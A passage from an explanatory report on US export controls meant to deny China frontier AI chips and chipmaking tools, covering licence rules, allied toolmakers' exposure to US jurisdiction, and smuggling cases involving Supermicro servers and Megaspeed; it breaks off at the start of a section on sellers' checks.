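# Denying a rival frontier AI hardware: whether it can be enforced, and what allies would have to do

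## What would it mean to deny a rival frontier AI hardware?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The policy is based on the fact that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, need enormous computing power, and most of the hardware that supplies it comes from firms in the United States and a few allied countries. A government that controls the hardware can hope to influence who builds the models. China is the policy's main target, and almost all the evidence on whether one country can deny another such hardware comes from the Chinese case.

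An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of these are multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators, including the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor supplies data fast enough to keep it running.

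A single accelerator is of little use for a frontier model. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need some 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Fifty thousand chips running without pause would finish in about 23 days. Developers do not buy fewer chips as their methods improve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that larger training runs give smoothly better results, which are worth so much that companies spend every saving on a more capable model. He was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to American models at lower cost. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, far more than its headline model had needed. It used the rest for research and other models.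 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that serving users also takes chips, so a company short of computing power has to choose between training its next model and running the present one for customers.

If Washington controlled only the chips, China could still buy the equipment to make its own. The first American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), therefore also covered chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect chips. Unlike a smuggled chip, which adds to a country's stock once, a tool adds to it for years if someone maintains it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Dutch and Japanese companies make several of the most important tools, so the tool controls also depend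 on their governments.

### Licences and measures

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for AI hardware under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them, according to the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The act covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

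A seller first looks the item up on the list, where advanced AI chips are entry 3A090 and computers containing them are 4A090. The seller then checks whether the destination, the recipient or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. If it does, the seller applies, and officials decide under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application. A licence requirement is therefore not quite a ban, and Washington can allow or block a trade by changing the review policy without changing the list. The 2022 rule used both kinds of review. BIS presumed denial for most applications but promised case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to plants in China owned by American or certain allied companies.

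BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips belong on the list. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. It performs about twice as many eight-bit operations, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from getting a higher TPP merely because it works with less precise numbers.

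TPP does not measure memory, though, and a chip with modest processing power and a lot of fast memory can be very good at running a finished model. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under the American limits, is one such chip. Amodei describes it as less efficient for training and more efficient for producing answers. In January 2026 BIS set new limits on both TPP, capped at 21,000, and memory bandwidth, capped at 6,500 gigabytes a second.

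Analysts add up different chips using another unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one H100. A chip half as powerful counts as 0.5 H100e. American and Chinese chips can then be combined in one total, but that total hides differences like the H20's.

### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

The main steps were these.

- October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips going to China, and for tools and American services that would help to make advanced chips there.
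- October 2023: BIS tightened the limits, with effect from 17 November. The law firm behind Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the package as closing loopholes. One of them was the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had been free to sell to China for a year.
- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) widened the American claim over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The same update brought HBM under control.
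- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- April to August 2025: the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them again in exchange for 15% of the revenue, a bargain that the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) recorded.
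- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and BIS moved that chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This time the government's share was 25%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
- 19 November 2026: a new rule took effect against Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, which BIS presented in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop them getting round the existing restrictions.

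The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these, and it never operated as its drafters intended. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that it would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with three new exceptions and an approval scheme for data centres that met baseline security obligations. It also placed controls on the weights of closed models, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to give buyers who accepted security conditions the best American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them, while keeping both from malicious actors.

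Allies and partners objected to being sorted. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a backlash abroad, followed by a shift under President Trump from restricting American AI technology to promoting its export (CNAS 2025). BIS had required compliance with most of the rule by 15 May 2025 but gave up enforcing it that month. The rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, and it was unclear which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In November 2026 a new rule rescinded most of it, but BIS kept its worldwide claim over foreign-made AI chips. In the same document, BIS partly revived the abandoned idea on a smaller scale by adding licence requirements for five countries outside China from which it feared chips would leak.

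Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written some months before the November rule, gave more weight to the lack of substantive updates after December 2024, which followed yearly updates under President Biden. Either way, the line between lawful and unlawful chips has moved several times, so any count of forbidden chips in China needs a date. An H800 in a Chinese data centre may have arrived legally in the summer of 2023. An H200 that reached China in 2025 was contraband, but an identical one could arrive under licence a year later.

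### Full denial, delay and a ceiling on quantity

Whether enforcement has succeeded depends on what it was supposed to achieve, and here officials and advocates have had quite different things in mind.

Full denial means leaving the rival with no useful access to frontier hardware. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called "Denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" a matter of geostrategic competition and national security (quoted in Defense One, 2025). The plan also called for new measures to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement*, 2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that the United States should "absolutely not be selling chips, chip-making tools, or datacenters" to the Chinese Communist Party. His reason is that China is several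 years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and the decisive period for building very powerful AI probably falls within those years.

The standard objection to an embargo is that it strengthens the industry it is meant to hold back. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and they could not improve without customers. If Nvidia is shut out, Chinese customers have to buy from them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, relayed this criticism as early as October 2022. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips for years before the controls, and that its chipmakers are still stuck. The objection is strongest against full denial, which would give Chinese firms their entire home market.

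A more modest aim is delay, where the rival still reaches the frontier, but later. The best-known statement of this aim came from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, in September 2022, a few weeks before the first rule. In a speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Sullivan said the United States had once been content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal doesn't specify how large the lead should be, and in its most extreme form it is hard to distinguish from full denial. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) interpreted the rules that followed as an attempt to "freeze" China's advanced chip production.

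In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the existing lead in frontier capabilities was "at least several months". It thought a lead of 12 to 24 months might be within reach with tighter controls and action against Chinese companies that copy the abilities of American models by training on their output. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that such a policy would hold back, which is a reason for some caution about its forecasts. It was also describing a lead in models, while Sullivan was speaking of foundational technologies such as chips, and a country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models.

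A ceiling on quantity allows that some hardware will get through and tries to keep the total below the level that matters. Amodei took this view in a January 2025 essay, a year before the call for a complete refusal. Amodei wrote that the controls were designed to stop China from getting millions of chips, not "a few tens of thousands", and argued that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but that it is hard to hide ten billion, let alone a hundred. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* sets a similar test, in which the controls succeed if they prevent large-scale smuggling and if Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC cannot offer China a workable substitute.

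BIS has since set a legal cap, though a far looser one than Amodei wanted. Under its January 2026 rule, an exporter of H200s must certify that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to US customers. The cap applies product by product, so it does not limit China's total computing power. The rule is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's language about denial six months earlier.

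The same amount of smuggling can be a failure or a tolerable loss, depending on what the controls are meant to achieve. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI's inputs, puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. If the aim was to deny China the hardware entirely, the controls failed, even at the low end of the range.

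If the aim had been to keep China below a fifth of the world's AI computing power, that ceiling would have held. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes for itself, and 72% in the United States. Even if that estimate missed every smuggled chip, adding them would raise China's share only to about 14%. But if 660,000 H100e was a third of China's total, China had about two million by the end of 2025, and a ceiling set at "millions of chips" was already starting to fail.

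If the aim is to delay a rival, the same leak can be converted very roughly into months of lead lost. Amodei guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability about fourfold each year. A developer with a quarter of the computing power would then reach that level a year late. On the middle estimate, smuggling multiplied China's computing power by 1.5, and log 1.5 divided by log 4 is 0.29 of a year, or between three and four months. This calculation assumes that all the chips go into training and that everyone learns the new methods at once. Neither is true, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Losing three or four months would be modest against a two-year lead, but it could be half of a lead of several months.

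## Who makes the parts China cannot, and how far does US law reach them?

No country makes a frontier AI accelerator on its own. An American company usually designs it, a Taiwanese company manufactures the chip, a South Korean company supplies the memory, and all of them rely on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. China has companies at almost every stage, but not all of them can replace their foreign counterparts.

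Whether China can replace a foreign chipmaking tool depends on what counts as a replacement. Under the U.S. Senate bill *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a Chinese tool would count only if China could make enough of them to meet 75% of demand from the adversary countries, and if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as satisfied with it as with the market leader's on cost, speed, reliability and precision. A tool that fails this test can still make AI chips, slowly and at great expense, so anyone aiming at full denial has to account for such tools too.

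### From design to server

American companies do most accelerator design. Nvidia leads, AMD competes with it, and Google designs its own chips with help from Broadcom. China also has capable designers, such as Huawei and Cambricon, but it is weaker in the software that engineers use to lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate that market, while Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean cover only part of the work for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required a licence for this software when the seller knows that a customer will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. It also put the digital keys that unlock or renew a program under the same controls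 as the program.

A foundry then prints the design onto silicon. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators, including Nvidia's, and its main rivals at the leading edge are Samsung and Intel. China's substitute for TSMC is its best foundry, SMIC, which was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 and is developing a newer 5-nanometre process. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts the cost of the 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50% above TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%, at which four out of five chips are scrap.

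Chinese designers would prefer to order from TSMC. To stop them, BIS requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips if they were designed by a company BIS has not approved. The November 2026 rule left foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that the change depends on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

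Three companies make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They stack ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, and join them with vertical wires through the silicon. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, started on HBM years later and is still trying to catch up.

Since December 2024, BIS has applied a presumption of denial to license applications for HBM going to Chinese companies. The conditions of an exception for slower HBM suggest how hard it is to track a small component. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the plant that will package it. Unless that plant belongs to a company from the United States or a listed partner country, it must send the finished chips back to the memory seller, who counts the memory units inside. If the count is off by more than 1%, the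 seller must resolve the discrepancy before shipping any more.

Packaging mounts the memory beside the processor. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips, with some help from Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor. The Chinese companies JCET and Tongfu are among the largest packagers in the world, though much of their business is in simpler products. The American Enterprise Institute counts advanced packaging as one of three bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips, along with memory and processors, and considers processors the hardest to replicate.

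The last step is to build the accelerators into servers. Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan do this, as do Dell and Supermicro in the United States. Lenovo and Inspur do it in large volumes in China, so China needs no foreign help with this step once it has the chips.

### The tools behind the chips

Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser in each machine vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and mirrors direct the light onto the wafer. Two German companies supply the parts that are hardest to make. Zeiss supplies the mirrors and Trumpf the laser. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million.

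The next-newest kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses a longer wavelength of 193 nanometres and sharpens the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML ships about 90% of these machines, also with Zeiss optics, and Japan's Nikon makes most of the rest. A foundry without EUV can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times (multi-patterning). A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and on an immersion machine the dozen or so most critical layers need two, three or four exposures each. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a Chinese plant uses one and a half to two times as many immersion-machine hours per wafer as TSMC, which has EUV.

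No Chinese company could match ASML on resolution or speed when the institute published its report in April 2026. SMIC has been testing an immersion lithography machine, reportedly built in China, that was meant for 28-nanometre chips but might reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning. Testing is still far from volume production, and the machines used to make Huawei's chips are still mostly Dutch.

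Deposition machines lay down films that can be a few atoms thick, and etching machines cut patterns into them. The leading makers are Applied Materials and Lam Research in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Tokyo Electron also makes most of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the exposed pattern. China has made more progress on deposition and etching machines than on other chipmaking equipment. AMEC sells etching machines, Naura sells both kinds, and Chinese chipmakers use them in large numbers.

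China still lacks some specialised chipmaking machines. The U.S. Senate bill targets tools that China cannot replace, so its list suggests where its sponsors see gaps. Besides immersion lithography machines, the bill names cryogenic etchers (which work at very low temperatures), cobalt deposition machines, and machines that cut and fill the vertical connections in stacked chips. HBM makers need that last kind, so a shortage of tools would hold back China's memory production as well as its processor production.

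Inspection machines detect defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one below. KLA in California leads this market, and Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec in Japan are strong in parts of it. Chinese companies such as Skyverse sell inspection machines mainly for older generations of chip, and China depends on imports more for inspection than for etching. This dependence is a problem for a foundry that relies on multi-patterning, because each extra exposure adds a chance of misalignment.

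### How Washington claims goods made abroad

The United States can stop Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from exporting their American-made machines without anyone else's consent. ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC and SK Hynix are foreign companies that mostly ship from foreign factories, so BIS has to find a connection between their products and the United States to control what they sell.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US export rules cover everything in the United States and everything made there, wherever it is now. They also cover a foreign product if enough of its content is American, or if it was made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Foreign products covered by these rules go through the same licence checks as American ones.

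Under the de minimis rule, a product falls outside American authority if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value. The seller calculates this share, counting only parts that would themselves need a licence for the product's destination. The 25% limit applies to China, but for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%.

A percentage threshold works badly for chipmaking tools, because a part the machine cannot run without may be a small share of its price. BIS has therefore set the threshold at zero for some tools. A listed tool going to China is covered if it contains even one controlled American chip, unless an exemption applies. BIS also set a zero threshold for one other class of lithography machine if the buyer will use it to make advanced processors, but that threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has it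 on its own control list.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) can cover a foreign product that contains nothing American, because it is based on how the product was made. It applies when the product is the direct result of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant with a "major component" that is itself the direct result of such technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single American etching machine in a Taiwanese factory can be enough to bring the factory's chips within the rule.

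Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that publishes guidance for exporters, counted eleven types of direct product rule in October 2026. Each combines a list of products with a list of destinations or recipients. The rule for AI chips covers restricted accelerators shipped anywhere in the world, so the United States has authority over a restricted Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a third country.

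For chipmaking tools, BIS went further in December 2024. A tool now meets the product test if it contains something, such as a chip, from a plant that uses American-derived equipment. BIS found from supply-chain data that such equipment is so common in chip factories that it presumes every chip was made with at least one American tool. Nearly every modern machine contains chips, so BIS can claim jurisdiction over nearly every tool on its lists. A seller who thinks its tool isn't covered has to resolve any doubt before shipping, and BIS treats a seller who has "reason to know" where a product is going as if it knew.

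The Entity List restricts sales to named recipients. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed company with the items its entry covers, even if they could supply the same items to an unlisted company without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 companies in December 2024, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024). BIS says some of the new entries are for addresses in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

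A plain Entity List entry mainly affects American goods. To cover more foreign-made goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds a numbered footnote to a company's entry. Footnote 1 marks Huawei and its affiliates, Footnote 4 companies linked to supercomputing, and Footnote 5, created in December 2024, companies involved in making advanced chips. Footnote 5 covers a wider range of tools than the countrywide ban on sales to China. By August 2026 BIS had extended the same rule to any factory in China that makes advanced processors or memory, listed or not, provided the seller knows what the factory makes. To allow for competition, officials review a license application case by case if a foreign product outside the American rules does the same job, unless the company's entry provides otherwise.

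### The exempt countries and the suspended subsidiaries rule

BIS claimed jurisdiction over nearly every advanced tool but exempted most of the countries that make them. The December 2024 rule lists 33 exempt countries: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and 29 European countries, including the Netherlands and Germany. It leaves out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. BIS said the exempt governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal power to control the important tools themselves. Other countries can get the same treatment under the countrywide rule by adding the same tools to their own control lists and applying the same licensing policy.

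The exemption does not help a Chinese-owned company operating from an exempt country. It also depends partly on where the shipment starts, so a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that can supply a Footnote 5 company from home without an American licence may need one to ship from Malaysia. It applies only to the rules on tools, and Timewell points out that shipments from Japan still come under the rule for AI chips and under Footnotes 1 and 4. US law might therefore allow a Japanese toolmaker to supply a Chinese chip factory but not one that belongs to Huawei.

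Because the Entity List restricts companies by name, a listed company can try to avoid it by using another name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to prevent this with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies combined. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

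The reason for the delay seems to be diplomatic, judging by the timing. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. Days later China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quoted the commerce ministry as saying that this carried out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks. For now, a seller does not need a licence to supply an unlisted subsidiary merely because a listed Chinese company owns it, but still needs one if it knows that the goods will end up with the parent.

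### A worked example: the Dutch scanner

Suppose ASML sells a scanner (a lithography machine) for $60 million to a chipmaker in China that BIS has not listed. The scanner contains $6 million of controlled American parts, including a chip, and is precise enough to be on BIS's countrywide list of tools.

American content is 10% of the scanner's value, well below the 25% threshold of $15 million, so US law does not cover the scanner under that test. The zero threshold and the direct product rule do cover it, but whether that has any effect depends on the country of export. The table compares a new machine that ASML ships from the Netherlands with an identical used one that a dealer ships from South Korea.

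| Test | Question | From the Netherlands | From South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% threshold | Are controlled American parts worth more than $15 million? | No: outside | No: outside |
| Zero threshold | Is there a controlled American chip inside? | Yes, but exempt | Yes: licence needed |
| Direct product rule | Is there a chip inside from a plant that uses American equipment? | Yes, but exempt from the licence | Yes: licence needed |

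The Korean column assumes that South Korea has no equivalent control of its own. Replacing every American part in the scanner would free it from the zero threshold but not from the direct product rule, because the replacement chips would almost certainly be made in a factory that uses American machines.

The scanner exported from the Netherlands is already subject to US authority under the direct product rule, but BIS has chosen not to require a licence. While that exemption stands, the Dutch government decides whether the sale goes ahead. BIS could withdraw the exemption by changing its own regulations. The American Enterprise Institute recommends extending the direct product rules to allied lithography machines only if diplomacy fails.

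### What happens to a foreign company that disobeys

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. But a US court cannot easily collect from, or imprison, people who live abroad and keep no assets in the United States. BIS can send investigators abroad, though its regulations commit them to working within the host country's laws as far as possible. A host government that thinks the American claim is illegitimate has little reason to help.

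The more effective threat is to cut the company off from American supplies. BIS can add it to the Entity List, or issue a denial order that bars it from receiving anything covered by US export rules. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, received a denial order in April 2018 after breaking an earlier settlement. It depended on American chips and software, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow so that it could buy from American suppliers again.

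The November 2026 rule applies the same pressure to data centres. Operators already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or "face future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster. That threat is serious for an operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs or can buy Huawei's instead.

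ASML would lose a great deal if Washington cut it off, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California for its machines, and these can't be replaced quickly. But cutting ASML off entirely would hurt the United States almost as much. TSMC, Intel and Micron all depend on ASML's machines, and Nvidia depends on TSMC, so the cutoff would stop the production of American accelerators. That makes the threat not very believable. Washington could more plausibly allow the American parts but forbid their use in machines for China, and the Senate bill includes that option.

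American and allied toolmakers also depend on Chinese suppliers for some of their components. When BIS tightened the rules in December 2024, it kept a temporary general licence that lets those suppliers continue to receive less sensitive American items to make these components. As written then, the licence expires on 31 December 2026.

Chinese toolmakers are the hardest companies to threaten with the loss of American supplies. BIS already requires a licence for a wide range of American items that would help them build chipmaking machines, and it added a number of them to the Entity List in December 2024. These restrictions give them a strong reason to find parts elsewhere, and once they have, the US can no longer threaten to cut them off. The threat works best on companies that still buy from American suppliers, and many of those companies are in allied countries.

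## How do banned chips reach China through third countries?

American rules require a licence to send an advanced AI chip to China, or to a company with its headquarters there. Until November 2026, they did not require one to send the same chip to an independent company in Singapore or Malaysia. Most of the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have described begins with a buyer in Southeast Asia who can order chips freely and intends to send them on to China, a practice called diversion.

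In the large cases, the chips travel inside servers, typically eight to a machine. A consignment worth hundreds of millions of dollars is bulky, and financing, storing, repacking and shipping it takes several companies, each of which leaves some record.

### From the order to the Chinese buyer

The fullest public account of one route is in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which prosecutors in New York released in March 2026. It concerns servers made by the Californian company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Prosecutors allege that two Supermicro insiders worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order.

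Company-1 ordered the servers as if they were for its own use. Its executives and the defendants prepared false records naming it as the end user so that Supermicro would approve the sale. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

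Every leg before the last looked like ordinary trade to an outsider. Supermicro, an American manufacturer, supplied its Taiwanese branch, which delivered to a paying customer. Nobody had a licence for the last leg, into China, and Supermicro's paperwork did not show that leg.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which collects the public evidence on smuggled chips, notes that selling them is not illegal in China, so dealers can advertise openly. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips had entered China between April and July 2025, and that one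 reseller, Gate of the Era, had handled almost $400 million worth.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers pay perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Even at the lower markup, servers that cost $510 million would sell for $765 million, leaving $255 million for the people along the route, enough to pay for many warehouses and false documents. Because the resale is legal in China, the United States has to catch the chips before they arrive. A Chinese dealer who loses one supplier can look for another.

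### The Supermicro case

Between 2024 and 2025, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, or roughly 80,000 chips in some 10,000 eight-chip machines, based on Epoch AI's figures. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of these servers reached China between late April and the middle of May 2025, but they have not said how much of the $2.5 billion did so in total. Those shipments ended at about the time the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements were due to begin, on 15 May, though that may be a coincidence.

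The value of the servers that reached China is probably well above $510 million if the rest of the indictment is right. According to a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Company-1 had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying, and most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers went there. It converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100 equivalents, and at that rate $510 million would be very roughly 29,000.

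The case now has four defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who is also a fugitive. The most serious charge is conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act.

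Sun admitted to conspiring in a plea, so at least part of the case rests on more than prosecutors' allegations. The plea does not prove anything against Liaw, and no court has yet tested the figures.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro and say the defendants deceived it. In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), Supermicro blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting round its compliance process. One of them, Liaw, was a senior figure who sat on the company's board and ran its business development.

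### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in 2023, has its headquarters in Singapore and offices and data centres in Malaysia. US authorities have been investigating it since 2024 for possible export violations, according to The Straits Times. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia had catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Most of the missing 50,000 seem to be recent models, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100 equivalents.

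A gap in an inventory is weaker evidence than a record of a shipment. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or in deliveries that arrived after the count. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

On 8 December 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a revised indictment in the Supermicro case. The indictment alleges that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), it also alleges that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud business but helps get Nvidia's chips to China.

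Shao allegedly financed the servers and coordinated their shipment to China. He owns several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that Shao used these companies as a front to conceal that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. If that is true, Megaspeed was an intermediary that placed orders through another intermediary.

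Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. It said in November that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with American export controls. It is conducting an internal inquiry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers in the first week of December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but promised to "get to the bottom" of it. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia also notified the American securities regulator that its quarterly report would be late while it examined possible export violations.

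Reports of the new indictment give no figure for Megaspeed's share of the servers, so nobody outside the investigation can say how much of the 50,000 gap it explains. Adding the two cases together could also count some servers twice if Company-1 bought them for Megaspeed's customers. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and Company-1 were different companies with different suppliers, but the December charges connect Megaspeed to the same group of people.

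### Smaller cases

In November 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals and two Americans with using a fake real estate business in Tampa, Florida, to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) reports that the men allegedly moved hundreds of chips through Malaysia. Epoch AI puts the number at 400, all A100s, the generation before the H100.

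ALX Solutions, a Californian company with three known employees, allegedly shipped about 1,600 chips. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that prosecutors charged two of the three. Nvidia replied that the case showed that smuggling is "a nonstarter", because its partners check even small exporters and because diverted products would get no service, support or updates. The lack of support must deter some buyers, but others have still paid a large premium.

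According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, three men tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company, intending to ship them to China through Thailand. Based on a plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global, Epoch AI believes that 1,776 H100s did reach China.

The smallest case in Epoch AI's table is a college student with six A100s, while Company-1 bought more than 78,000 chips. Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for about 252,000 of the table's 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), or nine-tenths. Their real share must be lower, because journalists and investigators are more likely to notice large schemes than small ones. Still, a policy that stopped only the large schemes would stop most of the known trade.

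### Why the sellers' checks fail

A manufacturer such as Supermicro is supposed to find out who will use its servers and where, starting with what the buyer tells it. Company-1 supplied documents that named itself as the end user, and a member of Supermicro's board allegedly helped arrange them.

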